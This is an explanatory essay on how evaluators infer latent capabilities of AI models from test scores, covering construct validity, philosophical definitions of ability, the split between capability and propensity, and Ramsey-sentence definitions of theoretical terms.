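# Defining and measuring latent capabilities of AI models from task performance

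## Test scores and the capabilities inferred from them

A latent capability of an AI model is an ability, such as planning or mathematical reasoning, that evaluators infer from the model's results on tasks because they cannot observe it directly. A test yields answers, and a rule marks each one right or wrong. Any further claim, such as that the model "can plan", is an inference. Psychologists have made such inferences about people for more than a century, and AI evaluation takes much of its vocabulary and some of its mathematics from their work. The philosophy of science offers ways to define something unobserved through its effects.

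Inferring capabilities from test scores can have legal consequences. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and lists benchmarks among the ways to evaluate them. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites the article and observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. Users and policymakers care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it scores on any particular mathematics test.

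*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) distinguishes performance-oriented from capability-oriented evaluation. Performance-oriented evaluation reports how a system did on the test, such as solving 80% of the mazes. Capability-oriented evaluation reports a property of the system, such as the size of the largest maze it solves reliably. The 80% depends on how hard the mazes are, so it will change if someone replaces the easy mazes with hard ones, whereas the maximum size should stay the same. However, capability-oriented evaluation requires understanding how the features of a task relate to the ability being measured, which is much harder for most abilities than it is for mazes.

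### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can add two-digit numbers. An *item* is one question with a rule for what counts as success, such as 37 + 48 with the rule that the last number in the reply must be 85. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, for example 200 such sums scored by the percentage the model gets right. A *test suite* (psychologists say "battery") is a collection of tests given to the same models, which might include these sums, a set of subtractions, a set of word problems and a geography quiz.

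*Test conditions* are everything the evaluator sets up around the model during the test: the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, the sampling settings that determine how random its word choices are, and the limit on output length. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) call most of these conditions the operational context in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They can change what the test measures. If the model has a calculator, for example, a perfect score on the 200 sums is evidence that it can use a calculator.

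A model's replies also vary from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run several trials of each item and combine the results. Suppose a model answers 37 + 48 correctly in three of ten attempts. Its average on the item is 0.3. It fails if most attempts must be correct, but passes if one correct attempt is enough. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, points out that this choice affects what the evaluator is measuring. The network includes nine countries and the European Union, but the terminology is not settled even in its guidance, which uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and adds that other people call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the activity as a whole.

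The ability to add is the *construct*, the attribute that the evaluator intends to measure, not the score itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance. The same description applies to models. An *operationalisation* is the choice of items and success conditions that stands in for the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides an operationalisation into a task and a metric, which together represent a "phenomenon". In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

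A sensible-looking operationalisation can fail to measure its construct. If, by accident, none of the 200 sums required carrying from the units to the tens, a model that adds the two columns separately and drops the carry would score 100%. The same model would score 55% on all 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to nine or less. It would score zero on a benchmark made up only of the sums that do require carrying from the units. "Adds correctly when there is nothing to carry" describes the model better than any of these percentages. Bean and colleagues give a real example. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and results on it are a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

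The metric can also mark a correct answer wrong, as when the model answers an addition problem with "eighty-five" and the scoring program looks for digits. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion, here correctness, with the metric used to measure it, since an evaluator who does so can no longer ask how well the metric measures the criterion.

Psychometricians, who measure mental attributes, call a quantity *latent* when nobody observes it directly. In this sense, even a capability that a model displays in every conversation is latent. Some AI papers instead use "latent" for capabilities that a model already has but that nobody has yet elicited. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, where they ask whether fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples) teaches a model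 new capabilities or brings out latent ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the word in the same way. "Not yet elicited" is a plainer name for this condition. The condition matters for measurement because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a capability that nobody has elicited may look just like an absent one to anyone who compares only demonstrated behaviour.

### What a single result leaves open

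Two-digit addition requires little besides the ability to add, but most interesting tasks require several abilities at once. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional arena that has to fetch a reward from behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall the reward is behind on the way there, and get over the ramps and around the wall. If the agent fails, it could lack any of these abilities, and the failure alone does not show which.

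An agent's results on other tasks can help explain why it failed one. If it does well on tasks with complicated routes and on tasks that tax its memory, poor navigation and poor memory become unlikely explanations, and a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely one. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation and turn it into a statistical method that estimates several abilities together. Even without the statistics, the same reasoning helps in choosing test items. One part of their test suite adapts an experiment in which primates watch a researcher hide a reward under one of three cups. The agent sees the reward drop behind a barrier and has to choose a ramp. It cannot return from the wrong ramp, so it cannot succeed by searching everywhere. Of the 598 items of this type, 359 require object permanence, and in the other 239 the reward stays visible. If an agent passes the items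 with a visible reward but fails those with a hidden one, the ramps are probably not the cause of its failures.

Success is just as ambiguous. Burden and colleagues imagine a reward that rolls to the left behind a barrier. An agent with object permanence should find it, but may run out of time by taking a roundabout route. An agent without object permanence may find it because earlier training rewarded it for walking forward some number of steps and then turning left. Moving the reward would expose that habit, but would be less effective at exposing the rule "go to where the reward was last visible". Burden and colleagues built this rule into some of their simulated agents, and it often leads to the same spot as real object permanence. An evaluator can distinguish the rule from the capability only by using an item on which they lead to different behaviour, and must think of the rule before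 writing such an item.

Triangulation also assumes that the control tasks and the hidden-reward task require the same navigation ability. An agent might navigate well and remember well but still be unable to do both together. Adding control tasks that combine memory and navigation, with the reward in view, can make this less plausible, though some combination will always remain untested.

The same problem is harder to see in language models. A wrong answer to an arithmetic word problem may come from a misread sentence, a wrong choice of operation, a calculation error or an answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a specific output format, such as structured data, which can be difficult in itself. They recommend testing these side skills separately and taking the results into account when interpreting the main score, an approach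 close to triangulation.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which scores support conclusions about the intended construct. It is a property of how the scores are interpreted more than of the test itself. The 200 sums without carrying are weak evidence that a model can add in general, but good evidence that it can add when there is nothing to carry. The same interpretation can also be valid for one kind of test-taker and not for another. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, but that score does not show that dogs have no intelligence.

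A benchmark can produce stable scores without measuring the capability it is meant to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark that ranks models almost identically on every run. Its makers had copied the items from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included the site, so the scores reflect memory for particular solutions. The chapter adopts a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a construct only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Scores alone do not show what caused them, so in practice evaluators collect evidence for and against an interpretation.

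Cronbach and Meehl used an invented psychological test to illustrate how a trait can be inferred from test scores. Scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also mind failing. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. No single finding would have been enough, and the conclusion still depends on a theory of anxiety to determine which correlations to expect.

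The example uses two kinds of evidence that were later named convergent and discriminant validity. *Convergent validity* means that tests of one construct agree with each other. If MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the much harder FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, then, as Kearns puts it, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs agree less closely than tests of the same construct. If MATH scores followed FrontierMath scores no more closely than they followed scores on geography trivia, the agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks would not be evidence of a specifically mathematical skill, because a general ability to do well on benchmarks would explain it equally well. This is a real concern with language models, because larger models tend to do better at most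 things.

High correlations with tests of other traits can invalidate a test. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, took their classic example from a 1930s study of a test of "social intelligence". Three parts of the test, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of other people's mental states, correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. The humour part correlated at 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the mental-states part at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. These correlations gave little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

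Campbell and Fiske also explained why agreement between similar tests is weak evidence that they measure the intended trait. Scores depend on both the trait and the method used to test it. Two multiple-choice benchmarks may agree partly because some models favour certain answer positions. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and one that asks for written proofs would be better evidence that both measure mathematical skill, since their methods have less in common. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in how the construct is conceived, and the correlation cannot show which.

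### Three questions about one capability

Much confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one: what a capability is, how much of it a given model has, and whether two tests measure the same capability. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A researcher can define two-digit addition exactly and still estimate a model's skill at it badly, because the test has only ten items. A test with thousands of items can give a score that is precise to within a fraction of a percentage point, even if no one knows what the score measures. Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order while testing different abilities, if the same training improves both.

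One simulated agent in the study by Burden and colleagues raises all three questions. It was designed to have solid object permanence in the cup tasks but to pass only 10% of the items in the other tasks that require object permanence. Burden and colleagues describe object permanence behaviourally, as acting as though objects continue to exist when one cannot perceive them. Whether this agent has it depends on how wide a range of situations the description covers, which more data cannot settle. The agent's level can be estimated, but an average over all the items would be a middling figure that matches its performance on neither set of tasks. If many agents showed the same split, it would be natural to suspect that the two sets of tasks do not measure the same capability.

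## What it means to say that a model can do something

Evaluators often write that a model "can" pass an exam or "is able to" deceive people without explaining what would make the statement true. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes a definition based on philosophical work about human abilities. Carro and colleagues cite it in their framework for evaluations. Harding and Sharadin start with a crude test and fix its faults one by one. Their running example is whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

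### From one success to reliable success

In the crude test, an evaluator shows Kevin one vase and concludes that he has the ability if he judges the vase correctly and lacks it otherwise. The equivalent for a language model is to judge the model by one answer to one item under one set of test conditions.

Kevin could pass by guessing. Harding and Sharadin make the same point with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or part of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some tiny chance of producing any text that a real language model can produce, including a working program or a correct proof. If one success were enough, a lucky run would show that UNIFORM can program. The first requirement for a definition is therefore *reliability*. The more consistently a model succeeds across many items, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. How much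 consistency is enough depends on the ability, and for hate speech a single instance may be cause for concern.

A person or a model can also perform below their ability. Kevin may misjudge a vase because the room is dark, but he still has his expertise. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability *competence* and its display on a particular occasion *performance*. The second requirement for a definition is that it distinguish the two. The same language model may fail a task with one prompt and succeed with another, and Harding and Sharadin take this to mean that the second prompt is better at eliciting an ability the model already had.

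Under one definition that meets both requirements, a model can do something if there are *some* test conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the items. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox account and think most machine-learning researchers implicitly accept it. By this definition, UNIFORM lacks the ability because no test conditions make it reliable. Kevin still has his ability in the dark because he would do well in good light.

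### Right answers by coincidence

The orthodox account is still too permissive. Suppose Kevin judges every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels. Or suppose he picks out the vases in the worst condition, and these happen to be the forgeries. He is reliable in both cases, but he would fail on a new vase in the first and a well-preserved forgery in the second. Harding and Sharadin's third requirement, *non-coincidence*, is that a definition should not count accidental success as evidence of an ability and should help evaluators recognise such success.

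Their example for language models is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that replies "57" gives the correct sum, but only because the prompt contained it. If every prompt in a test supplied the answer this way, a model that cannot add would reliably answer correctly, and under the orthodox account it would count as able to add.

Real evaluations have run into the same problem. Harding and Sharadin describe work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on simple rules, such as answering "yes" when the sentences shared enough words, and did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, which was less common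 in pictures of harmless growths.

### What counts as trying

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, a model can do X if, under some test conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the items when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. "Trying" refers only to this explanation of the output and does not imply that the model has intentions.

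They also give a practical test for trying, in which the evaluator changes the input and watches the output. An output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

- It changes when the evaluator alters the input in a way that matters to X.
- It stays the same when the evaluator alters the input in a way that does not matter to X.

If a model is adding, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model following the instruction to output 57 fails the first condition, because it will also answer "57" to 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin's other example is a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60, whatever the question. If the model happens to reply "57", it will probably fail the second condition, since even replacing "+" with "plus" is likely to produce a different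 number.

A full evaluation tests the model under several sets of conditions. For each set, the evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts and calculates the success rate for the rest. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model is given 200 sums, replies to 60 with a joke, and gets 133 of the other 140 right. Its ordinary score is 66.5%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. If it had attempted only five sums, five correct answers would be weak evidence that it can add.

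Defining ability in terms of trying would be circular if evaluators could recognise an attempt only by its success. The two conditions avoid this because neither refers to the correct answer. For example, a model whose sums were always one too high would count as trying to add and failing every time.

However, these conditions alone cannot identify addition. A model that multiplied the numbers would also meet them, answering 782 for 23 and 34 and 816 for 24 and 34, and giving the same answers when the questions were reworded. So would a model that had memorised 23 + 34 and guessed at unfamiliar sums, as long as the guess was not 57. Harding and Sharadin propose looking for inputs on which the rival explanations predict different outputs. To detect memorisation, for example, evaluators can check whether the model gets unseen items right, but this makes correctness part of the test of whether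 the model is trying to add.

Systematic errors show why that matters. When the model that drops the carry answers 75 to 37 + 48, one evaluator might say that it tried to add and failed. Another might say that it was doing something else, since "adding without carrying" explains all its answers, right and wrong. The second evaluator would discard the wrong answers as non-attempts, and someone who did this freely could make almost any model look capable. A careless evaluator can therefore apply the definition in a circular way, even though the definition itself is not circular. Harding and Sharadin reduce this danger by asking evaluators to commit to a test for trying in advance. Reporting how many outputs were discarded, and why, would reduce it further.

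Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits of the practical test. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so it is hard to find an irrelevant one. No test of behaviour can distinguish two capabilities that always lead to the same behaviour. Evidence from inside the model may help in such cases. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that internal representations drive some of what these models do, so memorisation and table look-up cannot be the whole explanation. The paper also describes techniques for studying these representations.

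### Why a benchmark cannot define an ability

Defining a capability by the test that measures it would be simpler and would leave little room for argument about hidden properties, but capabilities would then depend on how they are measured. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) does something like this, defining capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol", so a new protocol means a new capability. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) requires a capability to be observable in at least one reference application and to have a declared measure, so a skill that nobody has measured is not a capability, even if many people rely on it.

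Harding and Sharadin object that most abilities have no benchmark. Nobody is likely to build one for organising a particular person's calendar, and it is hard to say in advance what would count as success at writing beautiful poetry or making new scientific discoveries. People still make reasonable judgements about such abilities, usually from a model's results on other tasks.

A benchmark tests one version of an ability, which may differ from the version users need. For example, a benchmark for judging whether film reviews are positive may contain few reviews of romantic comedies, even if the model will mostly see those in use. Even if a benchmark matched the ability perfectly, doing well on it would not be the same as having the ability, because a model could memorise the answers. Benchmarks can still provide evidence of an ability, and Harding and Sharadin expect evaluators to take most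 of their test items from existing benchmarks.

### Where the model ends

A claim about what "the model" can do also depends on what counts as the model. The core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. To get text from it, developers add a tokeniser, which splits the input into tokens, and a procedure for choosing the next token from the scores. Commercial products may also include hidden instructions, content filters and tools such as web search.

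Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and treat everything else as test conditions. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that anything evaluators hold fixed in all their tests can count as part of the model. They would count a complex system that links many calls to a language model as a new model.

This choice can change whether we say a model has an ability. Suppose a model gets long multiplications wrong by itself but right with a calculator. If the calculator is a test condition, the model reliably succeeds under some test conditions, so the definition, read literally, implies that the core function can do long multiplication. Most people would say that only the model and calculator together can do it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from the help it receives on a given occasion. If evaluators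 report what help the model had, readers can decide which of the two claims they care about.

If a filter blocked every harmful text that a model produced, Harding and Sharadin would say that the model still had the general ability to produce such texts, but that the model and filter together did not. A system can also have an ability in one setting but not in general. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who sold only vases that Kevin had already seen, he could do the job well without being able to detect forgeries elsewhere.

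Fine-tuning changes the core function, so Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a different model. But if a very small amount of fine-tuning makes a model good at a task, they take this as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability.

### Abilities, dispositions and obstacles

Philosophers have applied similar definitions to people, and some of the problems they found also arise for AI models. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) discuss a version of the orthodox account, which they trace to Risto Hilpinen and David Lewis. On this version, someone can do whatever is compatible with the relevant facts about them and their situation. Their counterexample is Susie, a child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Nothing about her rules out a bullseye on her next throw, so the account implies that she can hit one. In one sense she can, since it could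 happen, but we would hesitate to say that she is able to. *Ability and Possibility* attributes many of the account's problems to treating accidental success as proof of ability. Harding and Sharadin's version requires reliability, which would solve the problem with Susie but not the one with Kevin's memorised vases.

The conditional analysis, which has roots in the work of David Hume, holds that people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. It has counterexamples. For example, a skilled golfer may try an easy shot and miss, even though she was able to make it. The analysis can handle this case by requiring that she would succeed reliably, rather than every time.

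A harder case is that of Larry, who has a pathological fear of red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but nothing could induce him to try, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to. Harding and Sharadin describe a parallel case in AI, in which safety training is so effective that no prompt can get a model to try to write hate speech. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability.

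Harding and Sharadin are willing to adopt a solution from Mandelkern and colleagues, who hold that a person can do something if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried to perform it, they would do that thing. Taking a sweet is not practically available to Larry. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as the action. This makes availability a matter of degree, and they do not say how high the probability must be.

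In another of Mandelkern and colleagues' examples, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and does not know which. She can press any of them, including the winning one, but it is not clear that she is able to win the prize. Similarly, a language model might reliably solve a problem with only one prompt in a million. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model has the ability even if nobody finds that prompt. Whether a user is able to solve the problem with the model is a separate question, because a user who does not know the prompt is in the same position as Lizzie.

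Other philosophers compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. The "new dispositionalists", including Kadri Vihvelin, hold that an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to do it (Vetter and Jaster 2017, *Dispositional accounts of abilities*). A fragile vase in bubble wrap is still fragile, even though it won't break if someone knocks it over. Philosophers say that the wrapping *masks* the disposition, and Harding and Sharadin say the same of a perfect content filter. Safety training is harder to classify because it changes the model itself. Vetter and Jaster show that the dispositional account shares some of the conditional analysis's problems. *Abilities to do otherwise* argues that a proper definition of a disposition must include the circumstances in which we should expect it to appear. For a model, these would be the test conditions.

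*Outline of "Nihil Obstat"*, a sketch Lewis wrote in 2001, defines ability without reference to trying. Someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would prevent the action and would still be there if things were slightly different. Lewis was writing about free will, but the idea also applies to models. If a model fails a question and then answers it correctly after a slight rewording, the original wording was not an obstacle in this sense. A failure that persists through every small change is better evidence that the ability is missing.

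### When failure is not inability

Developmental psychologists have long had to decide whether a failure reflects a lack of knowledge or some other limitation. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. They might do so because they control their hands poorly, so researchers used a test that required only looking. Infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the unsupported object to fall.

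Allowing for such limitations can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn spoken English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which strengthened the case for a real difference between chimpanzees and humans.

Firestone applies the same approach to image classifiers. Some of these systems confidently labelled an abstract pattern a "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people similar patterns and a similar choice of labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. In another case, Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance.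 The limited choice of answers does not explain this failure, because people find the task trivial with the same two options. Firestone concludes that this difference between people and the networks was real.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) argues that researchers question a language model's successes more readily than its failures. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under "fair testing conditions". An earlier version (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) used "ideal conditions" instead. The new wording excludes conditions that are ideal only because they let the model succeed by luck, such as a test whose correct answers happen to be very common words.

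They describe three ways a competent model can fail. First, the test may demand an unrelated skill. For example, language models did well on analogies between strings of letters, but worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

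A model may also have too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that repeatedly refines its internal state before answering. They asked it to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of refinement, but the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Finally, two processes inside a model can conflict. Small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) can learn a general method while memorised answers still interfere with their results.

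A determined defender could use such explanations to excuse any failure, but Millière and Rathkopf's account sets some limits. The extra demand must be separate from the ability in question, and it must make performance worse. The counting explanation predicts that the models will recover once they have a tool that counts, and if they did not, that would count against the explanation. The explanation based on conflict between processes is more debatable, since one could say that an ability which other processes keep disrupting is a fragile one. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the general method inside the network and show that it works.

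They also warn against dismissing an ability because a model exercises it in an unfamiliar way. A model that adds by a method no human uses can still add, as long as the method works on new sums. This is compatible with Harding and Sharadin's ban on coincidences, which excludes methods that succeed by accident but not unusual ones.

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin would instead compare each model under its own best conditions, excluding conditions in which it was not trying. This compares what the models can do, but a customer who plans to use one fixed prompt may care more about how they perform with that prompt.

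### Capability and propensity

What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to interpret reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models to give answers people prefer. After such training, a model writes hate speech much less often, but some prompts still elicit it, and a little further training restores the old behaviour. They conclude that the training mostly changes how often a model tries to write hate speech and has little effect on how well it succeeds when it tries. They recommend reporting both capability and propensity.

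Capabilities and propensities also affect performance differently. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, assume that more of a capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best if the aim is to maximise the expected amount. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail even if they can do the arithmetic.

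Romero-Alvarado and colleagues represent this with an ideal band for each item, running from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. If *θ* is the strength of the model's propensity, the chance of success is

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* controls how sharply the chance of success changes near the limits, and A scales the result so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. The first σ term lowers the chance of success when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the model has too much. If there is no upper limit, the second term disappears and the formula describes a capability, which a model cannot have too much of.

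The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a model is biased towards red and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of models for colour bias, risk aversion, extraversion and the tendency to answer without knowing, using prompts to push the models towards or away from each. They kept the questions easy so that wrong answers would rarely be due to a lack of capability. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone.

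## Defining a capability by its role: operational definitions and Ramsey sentences

Harding and Sharadin's definition helps an evaluator decide whether a model has a capability, provided people agree on what the capability is. They agree on what it means to add two-digit numbers, but much less on what it means to plan, which no single task represents. One way to define a capability like planning is by its role, meaning the results it leads to and how it combines with other capabilities. Psychologists and philosophers have developed several versions of this idea, which differ in how much they imply beyond the test results.

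### One test, one concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it, a view called *operationalism*. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with beams of light are two concepts, even if the numbers agree. In AI, "planning ability" might mean the score on a particular set of 100 mazes, and a different set would define a different ability.

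Operationalism therefore makes it impossible to say that two tests measure the same thing. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, show this with a three-item test. For an operationalist, items a and b together measure one attribute, while b and c measure another. The full test therefore cannot measure a single attribute, and asking whether it does makes no sense. Adaptive tests make no sense on this view either, because they compare people on one ability by giving them different questions.

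Operational definitions can also leave out what researchers care about. A psychologist might define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate. Cronbach and Meehl object that this ignores, among other things, how much energy the animal has used. They also give the example of temperature, which people first judged by touch. The mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results. For example, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading. If "temperature" had simply meant what people feel by touch, nobody could have called the thermometer a better way to measure it.

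### Summaries and hypotheses

MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguished two kinds of theoretical concept that psychologists often confused. An *intervening variable*, such as a wire's electrical resistance, only summarises observed regularities, in this case how much current a given voltage will produce. A *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, is something researchers suppose to exist in order to explain the regularities.

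The two kinds of concept can be wrong in different ways. The psychologist Clark Hull calculated an animal's "habit strength" from four measurable features of its training, including the number of rewards and the delay before each one. If habit strength is only the result of this calculation, it "exists" as long as the equation fits the animal's behaviour. If Hull also meant some change in the nervous system, the concept has what MacCorquodale and Meehl call "surplus meaning", and the claim about the nervous system could be false even if every prediction came true.

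The same choice arises in AI evaluation. "Planning ability" can be shorthand for a model's average score on ten benchmarks, but then it cannot explain those scores. Anyone who says a model scores well *because* it can plan is using a hypothetical construct and needs further evidence for it. MacCorquodale and Meehl warn that writers can slip from one use to the other without noticing. Their example is Freud's libido, which may start as a general name for sexual needs and end up as something that flows and can be dammed up.

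### A network of laws

If no single test defines a hypothetical construct, Cronbach and Meehl argue that its meaning comes from the *nomological network*, the system of laws in which it appears. Some of these laws connect constructs with each other, and some connect them with things we can observe. A construct is acceptable only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observations. Two very different procedures can measure the same construct if the network connects both to it. This is why physicists can speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in the laboratory, although they measure them in different ways.

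When researchers know few of the laws involving a construct, its meaning is vague. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, and write that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is once they know all the laws involving it. Researchers also have to share a network to agree about a test. Suppose one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open attacks on other people, and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

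The network also looks circular. If the laws describe planning partly in terms of memory, and memory partly in terms of planning, someone who understands neither word seems to have nowhere to start.

### A toy theory of planning

The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way around this problem in "Theories", a paper he wrote in 1929. He did not discuss AI or psychological tests, so the following theory is only an illustration of his method. It concerns two capabilities of AI systems, planning (P) and memory (M), and it has one law for each of four tasks:

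- **Open maze:** the system must find a route through a maze with the map in view. Having P causes success, and systems without P fail.
- **Word list:** the system must repeat twenty words from earlier in the session. Having M causes success, and systems without M fail.
- **Hidden maze:** the map disappears before the system starts looking for a route. Having both P and M causes success, and systems that lack either one fail.
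- **Errands:** the system must put six errands in an order that gets it to every shop during opening hours. Having P causes success, and systems without P fail.

We can write the whole theory as T(P, M; O). Here O stands for all the words that we already understood, such as "maze", "solves" and "causes". Ramsey's method is to replace each new term with a variable and to claim only that something fits. The result is the *Ramsey sentence* of the theory:

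∃x ∃y T(x, y; O)

In words, there are two properties, x and y, such that having x causes a system to solve the open maze and the errands, having y causes it to repeat the words, and so on through the four laws. The Ramsey sentence doesn't contain the words "planning" or "memory", but it implies the same predictions about test results as the original theory. Four tasks allow sixteen patterns of success and failure, and both versions rule out all but four. A system can fail every task, succeed only on the word list, succeed only on the open maze and the errands, or succeed on all four.

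Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the idea with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and describes in detail what each did. The guests have never heard these names, but they learn what the names mean from the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

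The Ramsey sentence does not define planning, because the word no longer appears in it. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, adds the definition:

P = the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) and no other pair satisfies T(x, y; O)

In logical notation, with "ιx" read as "the x such that", this is

P = ιx ∃y ∀u ∀v [T(u, v; O) ↔ (u = x ∧ v = y)]

The definition of M is the same except that it picks out the second member of the pair. The definitions are not circular, even though the law for the hidden maze mentions both capabilities, because each definition uses only the old vocabulary O. Lewis allows O to include any term that people understood before the theory was introduced, such as "because" and "it is a law that", and not only terms for what we can observe.

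### What fills the role

Philosophers call whatever fits such a description its *realiser*. In the detective's story, the realisers are three people. In a theory of capabilities, they would be states or properties of the systems. Lewis gives the example of a machine whose behaviour people explain by numbered states. In state 1, for instance, a certain input puts the machine into state 2 and produces a certain output. Later, engineers work out how the parts move and find which physical states obey these rules. They need no further argument to identify the numbered states with the physical ones, because the numbered states were defined as whatever obeyed the rules.

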